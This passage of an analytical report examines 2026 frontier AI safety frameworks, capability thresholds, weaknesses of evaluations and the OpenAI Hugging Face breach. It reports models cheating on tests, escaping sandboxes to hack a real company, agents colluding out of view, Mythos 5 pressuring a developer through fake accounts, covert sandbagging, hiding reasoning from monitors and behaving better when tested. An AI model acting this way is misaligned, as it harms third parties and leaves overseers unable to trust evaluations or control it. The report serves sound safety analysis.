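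The time horizon suggests a smaller speedup. Anthropic said the horizon was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in an earlier period. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles the pace, but most of that change came before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Cutting it from four months to 3.6 increases the pace by only about 11%, and the new tasks make even that comparison rough.

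Unreleased models may explain some of the gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. The internal models make that interpretation hard to defend. If so, outsiders who test only released models will notice an acceleration late.

Both measures show the fastest progress in similar areas. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and its time-horizon tasks are mostly software. Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. It considered the arrival of reasoning models a possible cause. This is a serious alternative to automated research as an explanation for the earlier acceleration, because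 a new training method can raise scores quickly even if people do all the research.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's finding led many people to shorten their forecasts, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) within a year.

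### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic found it difficult, and uncomfortably subjective, to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The current threshold is higher, but Anthropic's judgements about it are now just as close. In August, the company publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version Anthropic shared with METR had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, yet wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

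METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up then rose. Mowshowitz cites a figure of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already met it.

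Part of the disagreement comes from what Anthropic compares the current pace with. To reach the threshold in its policy, the pace must be double both the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI and the rate the company would expect. Suppose that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Anthropic would then be well below the threshold if the expected rate means the rate without AI, but almost at it if the expected rate means a continuation of the old trend.

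Whether the threshold counts as crossed also depends on the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would count as crossing it, because the interval includes two. Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold is crossed only if the company determines that progress has doubled or expects it to. The policy requires less evidence about the cause, since it need only be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's promises about delay and external review can take effect once it makes that determination, so the company that would be bound by them also decides when the evidence is strong enough.

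## Why a low test score may not show that a model is safe

A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools, too little time or a badly worded task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI evaluation, argues that tests of behavior set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs the upper bound, because it has to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

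### How a capable model can fail a test

A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its full ability. In 2024, the safety lab Apollo Research observed that models that fail with a single prompt and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. METR found the same year that, on some autonomous tasks, the set-up affected results much more than the model version did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which reviews both findings, argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the set-up applies only to the configuration tested.

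A capable model might also miss a single question because its answers vary between attempts, the question is ambiguous, or the grading software misreads the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

Testing a model too few times can miss a real ability. The newer Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of three in ten on AISI's Cooling Tower range. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success (0.7³ = 34%). A reassuring result can also go out of date within weeks. The first version of Mythos Preview, which had not finished the range, had launched only a month earlier, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

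A small budget also hides what a model can do on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network lasted 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded more than half of Astra's eleven successes as failures. Refusals can hide knowledge too, and OpenAI's adjustment for them reversed one of Astra's four biology results.

Developers also keep improving the software around a model after they have tested it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously may complete tasks the model could not finish in one session, so evaluators need to retest the tasks the model failed earlier, even if the model has not changed.

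### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 20 attempts:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. For longer runs of failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The last column of the table shows what each limit would mean if an attacker tried 100 times.

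| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 straight failures are good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The median cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $429. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $129,000, which a large developer can afford. Running 300 laboratory trials would be much harder, because each attempt takes a volunteer several weeks.

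Extra attempts don't help if they all share the same flaw. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that AISI misconfigured so badly that nobody could have solved it, so even repeated failures would not have been evidence of low ability. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

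### Scores that are too high

Contamination and faulty grading cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. A model may have seen the answers during training, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. Some developers disclose whether a model accidentally trained on test material and whether this inflated its scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disclosed more about this for Mythos 5 than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards reviewed.

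A grader can also mistakenly count cheating as success. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the grading software for the answer. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a score because the models' own accounts are unreliable. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

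Some errors are simple mistakes in running or reporting a test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that Anthropic did not apply in the published runs.

An inflated score leads to extra caution about the model tested, but it can also make a later model look safe. Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one, a method that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already considered safe, the developer can treat it as safe too. A more dangerous model could therefore pass the comparison if contamination had raised the older model's score.

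### What good practice asks for

The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several wordings, prompting all compared models the same way, keeping test material out of the training data, and distinguishing refusals from inability. Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the problem with refusals. Using tasks that were never published, or were written after the training data ends, reduces contamination, but evaluators have to keep writing new ones.

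Testers should match the effort and resources that an attacker could put into using a model. Stelling and colleagues quote one framework in which the company promises to test with further training, teams of cooperating agents and the most useful tools, with resources "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". They gave this part of the framework a score of 75%. They wanted the company to state what resources it assumed attackers would have and to give more detail about its tests, including how much compute it would use for the extra training. Without a reported budget, a reader cannot tell whether a model was unable to do a task or ran out of time. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a result. Simula notes that some of Anthropic's headline scores depended on large computing budgets or on configurations that the public cannot use.

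Developers should repeat their tests as models and tools improve, and test more thoroughly as scores approach a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests first comparing the model with older ones, then testing a specific bottleneck, and then simulating much of an attack.

The margin below the threshold should allow for better tools as well as better models. If better tools might add ten points, the company in the earlier example based on METR's template should act at a score of 48% instead of 58%. METR found that the set-up can matter more than the model version, which suggests that the allowance for tools may sometimes need to be larger than the allowance for models.

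### When models recognise a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described a rise in this awareness from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI later found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Counting only these disclosures would have missed nearly all of the model's awareness.

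UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an even higher figure for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. This doesn't necessarily mean the model concluded that it was being tested. If it was equally suspicious during ordinary work, it might also behave the same way in both settings.

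Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of being tested affects what the model does. It found this awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

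Experiments on other models have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single test environment. Hobbhahn similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. If this pattern holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

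*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. Evaluators therefore can't correct a score by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the error depend on what the model thinks the test is for.

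During AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

Bad behavior in a test is informative even if the model believes the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behavior as important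 evidence of misalignment. Evaluators can also be wrong about what is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems.

Test awareness weakens evidence about a model's ability less than evidence about how it tends to behave. A model that breaks into a network during a test is able to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could hold back. Developers, including OpenAI, report that when they told a model to underperform covertly, they could not reliably detect that it was doing so.

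Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to counter models' awareness of being tested, including awareness they never put into words. It warns that without this access, governments and independent testers may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to expose bad behavior.

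### Arguing from safeguards when ability can't be ruled out

As models pass the tests meant to rule out an ability, evaluators have to rely more on other evidence. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and tentatively judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based its observations partly on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher.

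When a developer cannot make even this kind of judgement, it can accept that the model may be dangerous and argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Evaluators call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured set of evidence-backed claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model that might help make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that filters would block most dangerous requests, monitoring would catch most of the rest, and security would prevent theft of the model. If the model is about as capable as an earlier one that safeguards have made safe, the Frontier Model Forum would let the developer rely on that comparison, provided it applies the same safeguards.

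Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, and then that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the first argument were wrong. Anthropic considers harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but it is less confident about unknown misalignment that affects a model in every situation, and considers mitigation of that harm only "somewhat likely". Because the report sets out these claims separately, a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole report.

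Safeguards can fail together. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. But if a shared flaw disables all of them 2% of the time, they all fail in at least 2% of cases, which is at least twenty times as often. A developer may also overlook a route to harm, as Anthropic did when it left its contractors' rating platforms out of its February report.

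Confidence in safeguards also depends on null results, but testers who find no way past a filter have not shown that none exists. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in material such as web pages. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent attempts. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the card's section on alignment to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

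A case may also hold for one model but not the next. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning reveals. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

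A safety case doesn't remove the need to show that a model can't do something, either. The developer no longer has to show that the model can't help with a weapon, but it may have to show that the model can't evade the safeguards. Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an example. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that behavioral tests alone can establish such a claim only if we assume that the model cooperates. According to the paper, pushing the model harder in the same test would not solve the problem, but an evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might.

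## What developers did when their models reached a threshold

Developers have mostly introduced stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability, even though no test had shown one. The table lists the main cases from May 2025 to September 2026.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Shown or not ruled out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Not ruled out | Released under ASL-3 safeguards |
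| June 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | First critical level for cyberattacks | Not reached, but the model passed a warning score set below it | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Not ruled out | Released under High safeguards |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | First critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Warning score passed, level not ruled out | Released with extra safeguards as a precaution |
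| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Not ruled out | Released under High safeguards |
| 2026 | An Amazon model | Material help with planning a radiological attack | Shown in a trial | Retrained, with updated filters, before wider release |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Not ruled out on 7 August; shown, in OpenAI's judgement, by 1 September | Some work paused; released on 3 September with limits on advanced hacking |

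Reaching a threshold changed the conditions of release, but none of these companies abandoned its model. Companies could often prepare before a model reached a threshold. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI outlined stronger biological safeguards because its models were approaching the High level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released ChatGPT agent under those safeguards a month later.

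Companies have also shown restraint without a threshold, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026.

Astra is the hardest test of whether safety frameworks work, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But by the time OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it had already slowed down because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

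### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had given them no direct access to the internet. But the models, running as many separate agents, could use an internal service for installing software. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet through it and used it as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model it calls Internal Model 1, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release.

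The agents were searching for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They broke into its systems by exploiting additional, previously unknown flaws and using login credentials that its users had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

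This happened partly because agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training may also have encouraged the behavior. When OpenAI re-examined a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had become more common as the run went on.

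Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already cheated to get the secret string they needed, but they kept going because they believed the grading software would also check their method, although OpenAI's version of the software did not.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responding staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been cooperating.

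Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical, so it had not given Internal Model 1 that rating. Yet Internal Model 1's agents used previously unknown flaws to break into a real company without human direction. They also shared discoveries across separate test runs, which let them achieve more than one would have expected from testing a single agent. A threshold helps only if the developer assesses the model before it can do damage, and in this case the break-in happened during the assessment.

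### Other models that got out during tests

The Hugging Face breach was one of several failures. OpenAI's test agents escaped at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Other developers' incidents often began with a human mistake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access during tests, and that the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Claude Mythos 5 also used fake accounts to target a real developer during UK AISI's tests.

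Checking the test configurations more carefully would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose models got past isolation that the company had tested. A developer running a strong hacking model therefore needs additional barriers in case the model breaks through the first, and staff who can stop the test quickly. Protections added only at release would have come too late in all these cases.

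### What OpenAI paused, and why

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and restricted researchers' access to it, according to an update OpenAI (2026) published on 28 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the breach.

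On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Some training and testing already met the rules and continued. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

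OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later. By then, 27 days had passed since it first said it could not rule that level out. OpenAI has not said when it originally planned to release Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was.

The table separates the measures that followed from the breach from those that followed from Astra's possible Critical rating.

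| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopping research models from running code or using tools with internet access | Breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Breach |
| Stronger isolation of test environments | Breach, then tightened for Astra |
| Pause in Astra work that failed the stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use, including outside training and tests | Possible Critical rating |
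| Encrypted copies of Astra and an alignment test before internal use | Possible Critical rating |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both |

OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. That is true of the measures specific to Astra, but the breach led to the two-week training pause, so the pause does not prove that the framework can stop training.

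The precautions took substantial resources, whatever prompted them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June, by contrast, staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue.

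### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

In its framework, OpenAI promised a halt for models that have reached the Critical level. It did not stop all work on Astra in August, but it could argue that it did not yet have to, because it had not concluded that the model was Critical. In one respect it did more than it had promised, because it paused some work when it only suspected that the model was Critical.

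It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its framework with the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This was consistent with the framework if the company had specified adequate safeguards by 28 August, and OpenAI says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Outsiders cannot check whether those requirements met the condition, because OpenAI was still rewriting the framework and has published a summary of Astra's safeguards rather than a general standard for Critical models.

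Even if OpenAI had followed the promise perfectly, the promise would still let the company end the halt by specifying safeguards that it considers good enough. The company does not need to convince an outside body, and the promise sets no minimum length for the halt. The framework separately requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

### The case that the framework caused a real delay

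The framework probably changed what OpenAI did in August. OpenAI disclosed within a day that Astra might be Critical, although nobody outside the company could have known, and then stopped work it could have continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

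The Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to single out Astra. The breach was a reason to secure all the company's research, but not Astra in particular, which had not been involved. Without the framework, OpenAI might have applied the same rules to Astra as to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some outsiders and OpenAI staff welcomed the decision. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign and thought it could guide other companies. She argued that pacing AI development means allowing however long it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. By this test, 27 days was enough only if OpenAI met those standards in that time.

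OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Its head of safety systems and several others in senior safety or ethics roles had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But he argued that more researchers would have left without it. So a written rule may work partly because it gives employees a public standard to hold the company to.

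### The case that OpenAI marked its own work

The opposing argument is that OpenAI set the standard, gathered most of the evidence and decided that it had passed. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Outside firms tested parts of the system, but the launch did not require their approval.

The timing makes this objection stronger. OpenAI had known since it wrote version 2 in April 2025 that it would need a standard for Critical models, yet it was still revising its approach 16 days before releasing a Critical model. It was also preparing for an expected public share offering, which gave it a financial reason to avoid a long delay. This doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because a company can build good protections quickly, especially if it starts from those on earlier models. But a company has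 less reason to rush if it writes the standard before it has a model to sell.

The evidence for the safeguards was strongest on misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial prompts designed to extract help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and the public version of Astra is also protected by filters. Four private organisations tested the model and filters together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both harmful assistance and evidence that the model remained capable while giving it. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks, added protections against them and kept testing.

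OpenAI also had encouraging evidence that Astra would not repeat the breach. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it, but it may have avoided the attacks because it recognised the test.

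The evidence was weaker for monitoring, which was meant to catch the failures that remained. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it would choose to hide its behavior, but a safeguard against misalignment has to work if it does.

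Monitoring of customers' use has other gaps. The monitoring system runs while the model is working, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some requests sent through OpenAI's developer interface, the system can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, including solving much harder mathematics problems without written reasoning. But the institute had too little time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it did not establish whether the model could evade monitors in practice. OpenAI had run some evasion tests of its own, but its release of Astra is still the clearest example of a developer releasing a model before testing was complete.

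OpenAI's claim that the framework guided a real delay is well supported. Its claim that the safeguards were sufficient is less certain, especially for misalignment, because OpenAI relied heavily on tests the model might recognise and on monitors the model had become better at evading.

### Doubts about unreleased models

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that the companies had reversed roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

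*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. They described models that were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it.

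These sources are well placed to know about problems that neither company has published. But they are anonymous, and worried staff may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show what proportion of staff share their view. Their more specific claims fit the published evidence. OpenAI had already found that Astra could control what its written reasoning revealed, and OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments.

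Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the control problem. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell access to products built on them. A third group thought companies should stop training new models.

Keeping a model inside the company reduces misuse by customers but protects much less against a misaligned model. Anthropic told Mills in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards, more computing power and access to the systems that a misaligned model would need to compromise. A company that cancels a public release but uses the model more heavily in its own research could increase the risk.

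The argument for stopping training is that the tests and monitors developers use to check whether a model is safe may stop working once the model can deceive the people who run them. One researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A developer that can't predict when this will happen may not know that it should have stopped until its tests are no longer reliable. On this view, it is too late to improve safeguards after a model reaches a threshold.

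This argument's weak point is its assumption that better methods will not arrive in time. Some insiders think they will, and developers may need capable models to find out which methods work. But that is a better reason for controlled research on existing models than for training much stronger ones. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it continued smaller training runs and safety tests while holding back its largest run.

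Both companies say they are willing to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. But some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. A voluntary delay is good evidence that a company will accept some harm to itself, but not that it will accept enough to threaten its position.

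### Whether a company should pause alone

The main objection to stopping is that less careful developers would carry on. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly for this reason. The objection applies even if the company that pauses is right about the danger, because others could still build the same kind of model.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. If a rival's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November estimate, it would grow by the following factor while another developer stood still:

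growth = 2^(months paused / 3.6)

If OpenAI began holding back its largest training run on 20 July, when it linked the breach to its models, the hold lasted 39 days. The time horizon of a rival's models would have grown by about 28% in that time, and would more than triple over six months. The gap between the companies would probably be smaller than this, because a company that pauses one training run can still do useful research and improve its existing models.

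OpenAI's pause doesn't seem to have set it back much. It released its most capable model on 3 September, and later disclosed that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, was performing better than any before it. This is good evidence that one company can pause briefly without ruinous consequences for itself. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, and the speed of OpenAI's recovery suggests that a delay of a few weeks may not give society much extra time.

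The argument against one company pausing alone also depends on who would take the lead. In August the obvious candidate was Anthropic, which had its own safeguards and a policy for assessing catastrophic risk. If the nearest rival is about as careful as the company that pauses, losing the lead for a few weeks would not necessarily make the world less safe. The argument is stronger if the rival has weak safeguards, or if the pause lasts long enough for developers of open-weight models to catch up.

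Anthropic wants developers to coordinate, and in June it called for a global pause in AI development. The frontier companies later signed a letter in favour of "pacing the frontier". But a developer that agrees to pace itself according to safety still has to decide what evidence would justify speeding up again. Freedman expects the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. These factors can conflict, since the models that are hardest to verify may also be the most valuable to sell.

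## Restricting who can use the strongest capabilities

A company that releases a dangerous model can still limit who can use its strongest capabilities. Developers combine several kinds of restriction because each leaves gaps.

| Restriction | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model inside the company | Misuse by customers | Insiders misuse it, thieves steal it, or it acts harmfully by itself |
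| Releasing it to selected organisations | Misuse by everyone else | A partner's employee, or someone with a stolen password, misuses it |
| Verifying users | Anonymous misuse, and banned users who return under new names | A verified person lies about their purpose |
| Filtering some requests for everyone | Harmful requests from ordinary accounts | Jailbreaks get through, and filters block honest work |
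| Protecting the model's files | Theft | Another developer builds or publishes an equally capable model |

All the other restrictions depend on protecting the model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without filters or identity checks. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

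In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to end employees' standing access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. An employee would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to get temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Such controls make theft by one dishonest employee much harder but are less effective against several insiders working together.

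### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The restriction had outside support, including from the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

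In June the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

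Anthropic said in that announcement, dated 2 June, that to its knowledge no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone and called its safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before, so they may have become ready that week, but outsiders had little time to check.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

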